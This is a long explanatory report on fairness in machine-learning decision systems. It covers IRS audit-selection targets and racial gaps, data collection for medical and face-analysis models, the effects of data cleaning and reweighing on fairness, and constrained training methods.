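| Overclaimed credits per audited return | $5,144 | $2,174 |
| Audits that find any underreporting | 89% | 90% |
| Returns with substantial business income | 3% | 93% |
| Total audit cost per year | $13m | $134m |
| Average cost per audit | about $33 | about $340 |

The credit model nearly reproduced the actual audit rates, which suggests that it is a reasonable stand-in for the agency's confidential system. Changing the target raised the tax found by 79% and, unlike the switch from classification to regression, did not increase fruitless audits. But the model with the new target found less than half as much in overclaimed credits per return, so an agency that judged it by those credits alone would see a large loss. Similarly, a hospital with only billing records would have seen a loss from switching to a model that predicted illness.

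Predicting who misreports and predicting how much is owed select different kinds of mistake. Credits often depend on which adult may claim a child, and the rules are hard to apply when parents are unmarried or a child moves between homes. Examiners found an error about dependents on an estimated 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. The people who owe the most hide so much business income that they appear poor enough to qualify for the EITC, and they are disproportionately not Black. They can owe more because the EITC was worth at most $6,143 in 2014, while there is no such limit on how much income someone can hide.

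The new target reversed the racial gap, so that other claimants were audited at nearly four times the rate of Black claimants. Part of this reversal reflects real differences, because audit selection based on perfect information about underreported tax would audit 0.74% of Black claimants and 1.63% of others, but the model exaggerates the difference. An agency that wanted similar audit rates could give some weight to each target, and Elzayn and colleagues suggest changing the target "at least in part".

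Higher audit costs would not cancel the financial gain. The new target would bring in an extra $1.8 billion for an extra $121 million in costs, or about $15 per additional dollar spent. Even at the much higher costs of the random audits, the new target would bring in about $6 per additional dollar. The researchers also ranked returns by predicted tax minus audit cost, and the racial pattern barely changed. Subtracting cost can produce a different ranking from dividing by it. In the earlier example, subtraction puts the in-person audit, which nets $9,630, ahead of the letter, which nets $977. Subtraction makes sense when the number of audits is fixed, and division makes sense when the budget is fixed. Because the agency has so few examiners for complex cases, it might have to audit fewer EITC returns at first.

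The choice of target explains only part of the gap. Perfect predictions of overclaimed credits would produce a gap of 1.08 percentage points, but the credit model's gap was 1.75. Its errors affected Black claimants more, possibly because the IRS uses birth certificates to check family relationships, and the father's details were missing for 54% of children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 37% on others'. When the researchers removed six influential features that were unevenly distributed by race, the model found similar amounts with a much smaller gap. Selecting features, the method lenders favour, can therefore help correct prediction errors, but it cannot remove the part of the gap that comes from looking only for overclaimed credits.

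Regression also does not always reduce racial gaps. Compared with predicting whether a return was wrong, predicting the amount gave Black claimants a lower relative audit rate in models of total underreporting but a higher one in models of overclaimed credits. A change that helps poorer taxpayers as a group will not necessarily narrow a racial gap.

### What the IRS changed

All of these gains come from simulations on past audits. The simulations don't show how taxpayers would respond to a new selection rule, or how much the agency would eventually collect of the tax that examiners identify.

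In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings on race. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the agency was considering fewer EITC audits and might pursue "broader tax issues" instead. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) said its own work had confirmed the general findings. It had made initial changes to how it selected EITC returns, and its tests suggested that these would raise the expected return on investment while reducing disparities. Werfel also promised to cut mail audits of several credits substantially in fiscal 2024, according to Accounting Today's *IRS to reduce audits of EITC claimants*. Kiplinger's *IRS Promises Fewer Audits of Earned Income Tax Credit Claims* described plans for further trials of the selection process.

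If the agency halved its EITC audits but selected them as before, the gap among claimants would fall from about 2 percentage points to 1, but Black claimants would still be audited at almost three times the rate of others. Only a change in selection, such as a new prediction target, could alter that ratio. The tax lawyer Andrew Leahey complained in a Bloomberg column that the agency had disclosed no specifics of its fix, and called on it to publish audit rates for different groups. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the new selection process works as the tests suggested.

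*IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported in September that audits still fell overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, while middle earners were the least likely to be audited. The IRS also has a stronger reason to keep checking credits. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025.

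Meanwhile, IRS audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The staff losses make it harder for the IRS to adopt the fairer target, because a typical EITC audit under that target needed about ten times as much paid examiner time in the simulations.

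## Collecting more or different data: hospital records and face images

The models of tax evasion could learn about every kind of return because the IRS audits some returns at random. Most developers have no such sample and train on records that a hospital, bank or website has already gathered, which often include few people from some groups. "More comprehensive data collection" is therefore a common suggestion. Several student teams suggested this in Black and colleagues' classroom exercise, and the researchers judged it correct but too vague to act on. A developer needs to know whose records to collect, how many, and whether they would help.

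### Three sources of a gap in errors

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error rate into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, because the features don't contain enough information about the outcome. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the extra error from using a type of model that cannot represent the true pattern, however many examples it is trained on. Variance is the extra error from training on one particular sample. Another sample of the same size would have produced a somewhat different model, and these differences are largest when samples are small.

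With N, B and V for the three parts, the gap between groups A and B is

gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

Each part has its own remedy, as these invented figures for the bank's loan model show.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 12% | 13% | 1 point | More informative features |
| Bias | 2% | 4% | 2 points | A more flexible type of model |
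| Variance | 3% | 10% | 7 points | More examples from group B |
| Total error | 17% | 27% | 10 points | |

This bank should collect more records from group B. If most of the difference were noise, more records would not help, and the bank would do better to collect additional information about each applicant.

Chen and colleagues also prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can equalise their error rates without new information only if it has more bias or variance than the best possible model. A developer who forces the rates to be equal may therefore level down by adding avoidable errors for the group the model serves better. Chen and colleagues consider this hard to justify in medicine, where each added error can harm a patient.

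### Estimating the benefit before paying

A developer can estimate variance by retraining on different samples of the data, but noise and bias are hard to separate when there are many features. Learning curves avoid part of this problem. The developer trains the model on, say, 1,000 records, then 2,000, then 4,000, and measures each group's error on held-out people every time. For many kinds of model, the error follows a curve of the form

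error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of examples from the group. The first term shrinks as the sample grows. The second, δ, is a floor made up of noise and any remaining bias, which more examples of the same kind cannot reduce.

Suppose the bank has records of 10,000 borrowers from group A and 400 from group B. It finds that with n records from a group, the model's error rate is 2/√n + 0.08 for A and 2/√n + 0.10 for B, so the model is wrong about 10% of A and 20% of B. With 1,600 records from B, the error there would fall to 15%, and with 10,000 it would fall to 12%. If each record costs $50, the first 1,200 new ones would cost $60,000 and narrow the gap by five percentage points. The next 8,400 would cost $420,000 and narrow it by only three. The last two points would remain if the bank then kept adding equal numbers of records from both groups.

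The floor is the hardest part to estimate because the first term is usually much larger at realistic sample sizes. The forecast also depends on the new records coming from the same population as the old ones.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on 32,561 census records, predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the true-positive-rate gap between men and women by 40%. They estimate that with unlimited data this gap would settle at about 4 percentage points, compared with roughly 6 when they used most of the records, but that the gap in false-positive rates would stay at about 8 points even with more records of the same kind.

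To see which new features might help, the researchers looked for people on whom the model did unusually badly. Among managers and executives, it missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men. "Manager" may be too broad a category to distinguish well-paid women from others. If so, recording the type of management job would help more than adding people to the dataset.

### Predicting deaths in intensive care

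The same researchers also used logistic regression to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The model used the 10,000 most frequent words in notes that staff at a Boston hospital wrote about 25,879 adults during their first 48 hours in the unit. It had an AUC of 0.81.

The model's error differed between the five ethnic groups by more than chance would explain. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 71%. Black patients had a much higher error than Hispanic patients, even though almost the same share of each group died (10.9% and 10.3%). So neither a group's size nor its base rate reliably predicts whether it needs more data.

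Chen and colleagues simulated data collection by training on increasing amounts of the records. Every group's error fell, and some of the gaps between groups narrowed. They then sorted the notes by topic. Among cancer patients, the error ranged from 12% in the best-served ethnic group to 30% in the worst-served, and among heart patients from 5% to 20%. A hospital could start by gathering more detail about its cancer patients, such as how far the disease has spread. Some of the range may be due to chance, because only about 570 patients were Asian, and only some of them had cancer.

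The experiment supports collecting data before constraining a model, since the gaps narrowed while accuracy improved for everyone. But it used only existing records, so it does not show what a hospital would gain by recording something new.

### Face analysis before and after a public audit

Companies changed their products after *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial services that label a face as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the China-based company Face++. Existing test sets had too few darker-skinned women to show much about how well the services worked for them. In one US government benchmark, they were only 4.4% of the people. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist classified their skin types.

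Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error in 2017** | | | |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
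| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| **Change by 2018** | | | |
| Gap between best- and worst-served groups | 20.8 → 1.5 points | 33.8 → 3.6 points | 34.4 → 16.7 points |
| Fall in overall error | 5.7 points | 8.3 points | 7.7 points |

Fairness and accuracy improved together. Darker-skinned women received most of the gain, and the services did no worse on lighter-skinned men, whom they already classified almost perfectly. Microsoft's remaining gap is equivalent to misclassifying about four of the 270 darker-skinned women in the test.

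It is less clear how much of this came from new data. In 2017, none of the companies described their training data in their documentation. Microsoft and IBM later said they had changed their training data, but they had also changed their models, and outsiders cannot separate the two effects.

Indirect evidence suggests that data mattered. Buolamwini and Gebru cite earlier research in which face-recognition systems from Western and Asian countries each tended to work better on their own populations. To check whether poor photographs explained the errors, they also looked at results for the South African portraits, which were consistent in lighting and pose. Microsoft's system misclassified 24% of the darker-skinned women in these portraits and no one else. The training data may also have lacked certain face shapes or hairstyles, so skin colour alone may not be the cause.

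The companies could not have trained on the test set because they did not have it, although they knew what kind of portraits it contained. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos misclassified 22.5%. General progress in the industry is therefore unlikely to explain all of the improvement, but the comparison is weak because nobody had tested earlier versions of Amazon's and Kairos's products.

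Guessing someone's sex is also a different task from recognising who they are, but a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found unequal accuracy in face recognition too. Developers of face recognition systems can also change the design of the network.

### Deciding whose data to collect

A developer who can afford 10,000 more records still has to choose between a balanced sample and one drawn mainly from the worse-served group. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents a test, AEquity, that needs only a small first sample. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. The test scores each group by how quickly the reconstruction improves with more examples. A higher score means the group takes more examples to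 learn.

The developer calculates the score for each group and for both groups together. If combining the groups makes the data no harder to learn, a balanced sample should be enough. If it makes the data harder to learn, the developer should concentrate on collecting data from the disadvantaged group. A large difference between the groups' scores on the same label suggests that the label means different things for each group. In the hospital data that Obermeyer's team studied, AEquity showed such a difference between high-risk Black and white patients when the label was cost, but no significant difference when it was chronic conditions.

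Gulamali and colleagues then used the test to choose training data for diagnosing nine conditions from chest X-rays. They calculated the scores from 1,024 images and built training sets of 30,000 images by sampling from existing public data. With an older type of image network, the gap in AUC between Black and white patients fell by between 29% and 96.5%, depending on the condition. The table shows the AUC for four of the nine conditions.

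| Condition | White patients, before | White patients, after | Black patients, before | Black patients, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Consolidation (fluid-filled lung tissue) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The percentages make the results look better than they are. For atelectasis, the model improved a lot for Black patients without getting worse for white patients. But the pneumonia gap narrowed because the model got worse for white patients. For consolidation, the model got worse for both groups, even though the reported gap fell by 29%. The largest reduction, 96.5%, was in a gap of only about 0.01 in detecting enlarged hearts. Gaps in other measures were much larger. The model missed diagnoses more often in Black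 patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, than in white patients. The new data cut this difference by 19 percentage points, or a third, which implies that about 38 points remained.

A vision transformer, a newer type of network, benefited less. AEquity recommended no change to the data for four of the nine conditions, and the largest gap, for pneumothorax, fell only from 0.074 to 0.070. But without any change to the data, the vision transformer had an AUC of 0.85 for atelectasis in Black patients, compared with 0.69 for the older network after the change. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the older network's main weakness was probably bias, which calls for improving the model before collecting more images.

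AEquity also reduced a racial gap in predicting deaths by up to 80% among participants in a national health survey. That result reflects the combined effect of adding data from Black participants and predicting death within five years instead of one.

### When more data makes a model worse

When a hospital has used all its own records, it can usually get more only from other hospitals, whose patients and practices differ. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe the resulting conflict. A larger sample reduces variance, but it may teach the model patterns that don't hold for the patients it will serve. In a simplified version of their argument, a hospital has n₁ records of its own and adds others until it has n. If d₁ and d₂ measure how far the two sets of records are from its future patients, the combined distance is

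d = (n₁/n) × d₁ + (1 − n₁/n) × d₂

If a hospital adds 3,000 outside records at a distance of 0.5 to its 1,000 local records at 0.1, the combined distance is 0.4. The hospital then has four times as much data, but the data resemble its own patients much less.

Shen and colleagues tested this by predicting intensive-care deaths at 12 American hospitals. Adding records from the hospital numbered 443 in the database raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. To choose which hospitals' data to combine, the researchers trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. The more easily it distinguished them, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to perform at the other, although the correlation was modest (−0.30). Differences in the patients' race, age and sex did not significantly predict this drop in performance.

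Adding data from similar hospitals improved overall accuracy more reliably than it improved fairness. At hospital 199, adding the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. But adding the similar hospitals reduced accuracy in the worst-served group from 75% to 50%. At hospital 443, the same strategy raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 58% to 83%. Hospital 199 had only 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a test set of 400 would include about seven, and one or two deaths could cause a change that large.

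Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied the same hospitals but looked more closely at individual groups. They trained on 1,000 patients from one hospital and then added 1,000 from another. On average, the best choice of added hospital raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points, the median choice raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. At one hospital, adding records from any other hospital improved accuracy for white and Black patients but almost always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other".

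The obvious rules for choosing a source did not work. Tan and colleagues found no significant link between how much a source increased a group's share of the training data and how much the group's accuracy improved. Neither adding only patients from that group nor choosing the hospital whose patients from that group were most similar reliably helped. Even when predictions were adjusted after training, the worst source lowered accuracy for Black patients by 5.9 points.

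A better guide was the difference between a group's predicted and actual death rates. This difference limits accuracy because a model that predicts 20% deaths in a group where 10% die must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. Sources that reduced the difference tended to improve accuracy. However, a hospital must obtain some of the new records and retrain the model before it can check whether the difference shrinks. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because death rates at most of these hospitals were between 5% and 10%. A model that predicts that everyone will survive would be at least 90% accurate there and find none of the patients who die.

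### Money, time, privacy and consent

Chen and colleagues argue that making a model fairer can require investing in data instead of giving up accuracy. The investment can be large. Shen and colleagues note that hospitals need years of planning and common record formats before they can pool data. A lender that wants to know whether the applicants it would normally refuse would repay has to lend to some of them, and the resulting defaults are part of the cost of the data. Gulamali and colleagues suggest that easier regulatory approval may offset the expense of collecting medical data, but they give no figures.

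Collecting data from a particular group also requires knowing who belongs to it, and most lenders outside the mortgage market don't know. It means asking that group to give up more privacy than others, and Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that a long history of mistrust makes such requests ethically difficult. People may also object to how others will use the finished product. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation which found that police face-recognition networks include at least 117 million Americans and that officers are more likely to search for African Americans. People whom the police are more likely to search for could reasonably decline to help make the software more accurate.

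Developers have often built face datasets without addressing consent. One large collection contains a million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the *Gender Shades* portraits came from government websites. In 2025 Sony released a benchmark made from images of people who had consented to take part. Developers can use such a benchmark to find a gap in performance between groups, but they still need suitable training data to close it.

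A small pilot can prevent some of the waste. Chen and colleagues advise estimating how useful a new feature would be before collecting it from many people, and a hospital can ask a possible partner for a few hundred records before negotiating for all of them. The pilot needs enough people from the group the developer wants to help, since seven patients are too few to tell whether the new data helped.

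## Cleaning and preparing data: missing values, errors and reweighting

Before training a model, a developer has to deal with blank fields, implausible values and wrong labels in the records. Companies that retrain often, sometimes every night, usually automate this work. But cleaning changes which people the model learns from and what it learns about them, so it can widen or narrow the gaps between groups. Developers can also deliberately alter the training data to make a model fairer.

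### How deletion changes a model

Suppose the bank has records of 800 past borrowers from group A and 200 from group B. Income is missing for 10% of A and 40% of B, perhaps because more people in B are self-employed. Many training procedures can't handle missing values, so the bank deletes every incomplete record.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 800 | 200 |
| Repaid | 480 (60%) | 80 (40%) |
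| Borrowers with incomplete records | 80 | 80 |
| Repaid | 48 (60%) | 44 (55%) |
| Borrowers left after deletion | 720 | 120 |
| Repaid | 432 (60%) | 36 (30%) |

Deletion cuts B's share of the data from 20% to 14%, which makes the model's estimates for B less reliable. It also makes B look riskier, because the deleted borrowers repaid more often than the rest of B. A model trained on the remaining records would probably refuse more people in B. If the deleted borrowers had mostly defaulted, deletion would make B look safer instead.

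The effect therefore depends on why the values are missing. Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025), in *Still More Shades of Null*, explain the three standard possibilities using job applicants whose salaries are missing:

- **Missing completely at random:** clerical errors removed some salaries, regardless of who the applicants were.
- **Missing at random:** the chance of a blank depends only on recorded information. For example, applicants with less experience may withhold their salaries more often.
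- **Missing not at random:** the chance of a blank depends on the missing value itself. For example, badly paid applicants may hide their salaries in the hope of a better offer.

A developer can count on the complete records being representative only in the first case. The other two usually can't be distinguished from the data alone, because the values needed to tell them apart are missing.

### The main ways to clean data

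The usual alternative to deletion is imputation, or filling in the blanks. The simplest version uses the average for numbers and the most common value for categories. If the complete records show average incomes of $60,000 in A and $40,000 in B, the overall average is about $57,000, which is far too high for most people in B. Predicting each missing income from the person's job and age would usually come closer. A developer can also enter a marker such as "unknown", so the model can learn how people with blanks differ from others. Some imputation is unavoidable, because a bank can delete an old record but still has to decide about a new applicant who leaves a field blank.

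Outlier removal finds extreme values and usually replaces them with an average. One common rule flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. Another takes the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles and flags anything more than 1.5 times that distance below the 25th or above the 75th. If those percentiles are $30,000 and $70,000, the second rule flags every income above $130,000, although many of those incomes will be correct.

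To correct suspected label errors, software trains a simple model and flips the labels that differ strongly from its predictions. This can catch occasional mistakes, but not a consistent bias like the one in medical costs, because the simple model learns the bias too.

Rescaling puts features on a common scale, typically by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Without it, any method that compares distances between records would give more weight to a feature with values in the thousands of dollars than to one measured in years.

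### Testing one step at a time

Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, examined 69 preparation steps in 37 existing pipelines, which used five public datasets. They removed one step at a time, retrained the model, and compared its decisions about the same people with and without the step. In a German credit dataset, for example, a feature-selection step changed the prediction from good to bad credit for 3.6% of men and 1.1% of women, so it favoured women by 2.5 percentage points.

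Missing values affected 7.4% of records in Adult, a US census dataset, and 20.2% in a list of *Titanic* passengers. Two *Titanic* pipelines that deleted incomplete records introduced bias, while two that filled in the missing values did better. But a pipeline for criminal-risk data removed more men's records than women's, and this affected fairness by less than half a percentage point.

Rescaling usually had little effect, but on German credit data the same rescaling step had opposite effects with a random forest and with a nearest-neighbour model. Resampling, which adds or removes records to balance the outcomes, had the largest effects and increased bias in three of four datasets. *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019) also warns that randomly removing records for this purpose can have unwanted effects on fairness.

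Fairness and accuracy conflicted to some extent. Of 63 steps, 17 clearly improved performance, and these had moderate to large effects on fairness. However, the steps that reduced performance most also tended to increase bias, so removing them could improve both performance and fairness.

### Automated cleaning across 26,400 models

In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues tested automated cleaning on five datasets and three types of model. The datasets covered income, credit and heart disease, with between 1,000 and about 379,000 people each. For each combination of dataset, model type and cleaning method, they trained 100 models and tested whether cleaning made a statistically significant difference. The table shows the share of combinations in the 2024 version of the study, for groups defined by sex, race or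 age alone. Precision is the share of people given the favourable prediction who truly qualify for it.

| Cleaning method and measure | Better | No significant change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filling in missing values** | | | |
| True-positive-rate gap | 15% | 48% | 37% |
| Precision gap | 31% | 47% | 22% |
| Accuracy | 44% | 44% | 13% |
| **Replacing outliers** | | | |
| True-positive-rate gap | 4% | 48% | 49% |
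| Precision gap | 15% | 61% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| **Flipping suspected wrong labels** | | | |
| True-positive-rate gap | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Precision gap | 33% | 19% | 48% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 14% | 24% |

Across both fairness measures, cleaning improved fairness in 17% of comparisons, worsened it in 33% and made no significant difference in 50%. It improved fairness and accuracy together in only about 10%. Replacing outliers was the worst choice and often reduced accuracy as well. One detection rule probably flagged too many correct values.

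The comparison models learned only from complete records, so the missing-value results compare imputation with deleting incomplete records. Imputation was more likely to widen the true-positive-rate gap than to narrow it. But the result changed when Guha and colleagues combined attributes, for example by comparing Black women with white men. Imputation then narrowed the precision gap in 52% of combinations and widened it in 6%, and it was slightly more likely to narrow the true-positive-rate gap than to widen it.

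The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. In the first version of the study, which Guha and colleagues published in 2023, cleaning worsened fairness in 22% of comparisons and improved it in 12%. Flipping labels improved accuracy in 90% of combinations in that version and 62% in the later one. The later version reports a bug in the benchmark software that sometimes attached results to the wrong cleaning method, which may explain some of the difference.

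A developer can usually avoid making a model less fair by testing several cleaning methods. The study covered 40 cases, each a different combination of dataset, protected attribute, error type and fairness measure. In 37 of them, at least one cleaning method did not worsen fairness, and in 17 at least one improved both fairness and accuracy. As with retrained models, the developer should confirm the choice on fresh data.

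### Fifteen ways to handle missing values

Because the true values of most real missing data are unknown, Arif Khan and colleagues started with seven complete datasets and removed values from 30% of the records, following each of the three patterns described earlier and a mixture of them. They tested deletion and 14 other ways of handling the missing values in 29,736 pipelines, using six types of model.

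Most methods left the true-positive-rate gap roughly where it was in a model trained on the complete data, whether that was near zero or, as in a bank's marketing data, about 20 points. BoostClean was an exception because it chooses the repairs and trains the model together. It cut the gap on the marketing data from 20 points to about 10 and nearly closed a 10-point gap on income data. But on the income data, its F1 score, which combines precision and the true-positive rate, was 0.08 lower than the other methods'.

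The researchers advise developers not to delete incomplete records ("Do not drop your nulls!"). The evidence is stronger for accuracy than for fairness. Deletion lowered the F1 score by up to 0.1 on a small diabetes dataset, but it made the model fairer on the marketing data. In that simulation, disadvantaged people were more likely to withhold information that would hurt their chances, so deletion removed some of the records that counted against them.

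Filling in missing values accurately did not guarantee a fair model either. On the diabetes data, four methods were about equally accurate for both groups, but the resulting models' true-positive rates differed between the groups by 4 to 12 points. These gaps also changed unpredictably when the amount or pattern of missing data differed between training and testing, which could easily happen if, for example, a bank redesigned its application form. However, the detailed results on such changes come from the diabetes dataset, which has only 952 people, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

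### Does any rule predict the effect?

No simple rule predicts whether cleaning will make a model fairer. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) favours filling in missing values (imputation) over deletion, but states that one method is unlikely to suit every model and fairness measure. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) describes an experiment by Fernando and colleagues on six datasets in which imputation was more accurate but less fair than deletion.

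Replacing outliers rarely helps, but correcting labels often narrows the true-positive-rate gap. In Guha and colleagues' study, marking missing categories as "unknown" did somewhat better than filling them in other ways, probably because some blanks carry information. In the census data, for example, a missing occupation often means the person is under 18. These patterns are useful but weak, and for most decisions a developer still has to try the options and check the results for each group.

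### Reweighing the training data

The simplest pre-processing method for fairness, reweighing, gives some records more influence so that group and outcome are no longer related in the data. If they were unrelated, the share of records with group s and outcome y would be P(s) × P(y). The actual share is P(s, y), so each such record gets the weight

W(s, y) = P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y)

In the bank's full dataset, 20% of borrowers belong to B, 56% of all borrowers repaid, and 8% both belong to B and repaid. Each borrower in B who repaid gets a weight of 0.20 × 0.56 / 0.08 = 1.4, so a mistake about one of them counts 1.4 times as much as usual during training. These 80 borrowers now count as 112, which is 56% of B. The same calculation lowers A's repayment rate from 60% to 56%.

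Cleaning the data changes the weights needed to balance them. If the bank calculates the weights first and then deletes incomplete records, the weighted repayment rates become 56% in A and 45% in B, so the data are no longer balanced. Calculating the weights after deletion would give the borrowers in B who repaid a weight of 1.86 instead of 1.4. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) found in an experiment that reducing bias before cleaning produced a less fair model than reducing it afterwards.

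A model trained on balanced data can still approve the groups at different rates, because it can use features that differ between them, such as income. Reweighing also trains the model as if both groups repaid equally often. If the original records are right, this tends to reduce accuracy. If they understate repayment in B, the test data probably do too, and the measured loss of accuracy will be misleading. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, therefore argue that researchers should measure both fairness and accuracy on unbiased data, which are hard to find outside simulations. Black and colleagues object more broadly that ad hoc changes to the data may improve a fairness measure without addressing the cause of the disparity.

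### What the FairPrep benchmark measured

Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, present FairPrep, a tool for comparing pre-processing methods. (An unrelated tool called *FairPrep* (2019) tests cleaning and tuning choices as well as fairness methods.) Besides reweighing, they tested three methods that rewrite the data:

- **Learned fair representations** replace each record with a summary that hides the person's group.
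- **The disparate impact remover** edits features so that their distributions match across groups, keeping the order of people within each group.
- **Optimised pre-processing** changes both features and labels, but limits how far any record can move.

The table shows the ratio of the groups' rates of favourable labels, where 1 means the rates are equal, followed by the share of all people with a favourable label.

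| Method | Adult census | COMPAS criminal records | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.36; 24% | 0.79; 53% | 0.90; 70% |
| Reweighing | 1.00; 24% | 1.00; 53% | 1.00; 70% |
| Learned fair representations | 0.60; 10% | 0.79; 3% | 1.00; 100% |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.36; 24% | 0.79; 53% | 0.90; 70% |
| Optimised pre-processing | 0.82; 25% | 0.91; 53% | 0.93; 69% |

These figures describe the training data, not any model's predictions. Reweighing scores a perfect 1.00 because its formula guarantees it. The disparate impact remover changes only features, so it could not have altered the ratio of labels. The researchers' conclusion that it has little effect therefore does not follow. The results for learned fair representations do give cause for concern, since the method gave a favourable label to everyone in the German data and to almost nobody in the criminal data.

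Oldfield and colleagues report model results only for reweighing, using logistic regression on the Adult data. Most fairness measures improved across a range of cut-offs, and balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, stayed about the same. The results appear in charts without exact figures, so they are weak evidence of how much accuracy a user would lose.

### Changing the recorded group

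Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, also remove the correlation between group and outcome, by randomly picking people from the advantaged group who had the favourable outcome and recording them as members of the other group. In the bank's data, moving 73 of the 480 borrowers in A who repaid would give both groups a repayment rate of 56%. A second version searches for the number of changes that best balances accuracy and fairness.

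They tested both versions on ten prediction tasks from five datasets, with six types of model and 20 runs each. The second version reduced the selection-rate gap by 47% and the true-positive-rate gap by 51% on average, while accuracy mostly fell by a percentage point or less. For two of the six types of model, the published table appears to swap the results for credit-card defaults with those for COMPAS, so individual entries may be unreliable.

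The gains came partly from levelling down. For logistic regression on the Adult data, the true-positive rate for women doubled from 18% to 36%, and the gap between women and men fell from 27 points to 2. These figures imply that the rate for men fell from about 45% to between 34% and 38%. Overall accuracy fell only from 82% to 81%, which doesn't reflect how much the results changed for each sex.

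The method also works only if the model uses the protected attribute as an input, since otherwise altering that field has no effect. A US lender could not use the method, because the law forbids that input. Reweighing needs the attribute only during training, but many lenders believe the law forbids that too.

### Old datasets and small test groups

Most of this evidence comes from the same few public datasets. Of the five main experiments here, four used Adult, from the 1994 census, and four used the German credit data. Guha and colleagues support retiring Adult because of its unclear origins and unrealistic mix of outcomes, and Arif Khan and colleagues left it out. The German data's documentation implies that more than 96% of the applicants were foreign workers, which is probably a mistake. Such problems could affect many studies at once, so agreement between studies that share a dataset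 is weaker evidence than it seems.

The German data also contain only 1,000 people. In one test that Guha and colleagues describe, the true-positive rate for applicants aged 25 or under was based on 23 people, so one different prediction would change it by more than four percentage points. The rate for young women was based on 15. Repeating the test with new random splits averages out some of the noise, but every split still uses the same 1,000 people.

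Researchers also can't check whether a suspicious value in anonymised public data is wrong, whereas a bank can ask the customer. Checking even a few hundred flagged records from each group would show whether the bank's cleaning software makes more mistakes about one group than another.

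## Changing the training objective or the network: tabular data, medical images and face recognition

Ordinary training minimises the average error across all training examples. If group A supplies four fifths of the records and group B one fifth, B's error rate affects the average much less than A's, so a model can be inaccurate for B and still have a low average error. To address this, a developer can leave the data unchanged and alter either what training minimises or the design of the model.

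### Training under a limit on the gap

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, present a form of constrained training that works with almost any type of model. To limit the selection-rate gap, it solves

minimise error(h), subject to |selection rate in group a − overall selection rate| ≤ ε for every group a

where h is the model and ε is the largest difference the developer will accept. In the original loan example, the bank approves 66% of A, 30% of B and 48% overall, so each group is 18 points from the overall rate. With two groups of equal size, an ε of 5 points would allow a gap of up to 10. To enforce equalised odds instead, the developer applies the same limit separately to people who would repay and people who would default.

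Most training software cannot handle such a limit directly, but it can give some examples more weight than others. The method therefore works in rounds:

1. Train a model without any limit.
2. Measure how far each group's selection rate is from the overall rate, and raise the penalty wherever the difference exceeds ε.
3. Turn the penalties into a weight for each training example, and retrain.
4. Repeat until neither a different model nor different penalties would change the result much.

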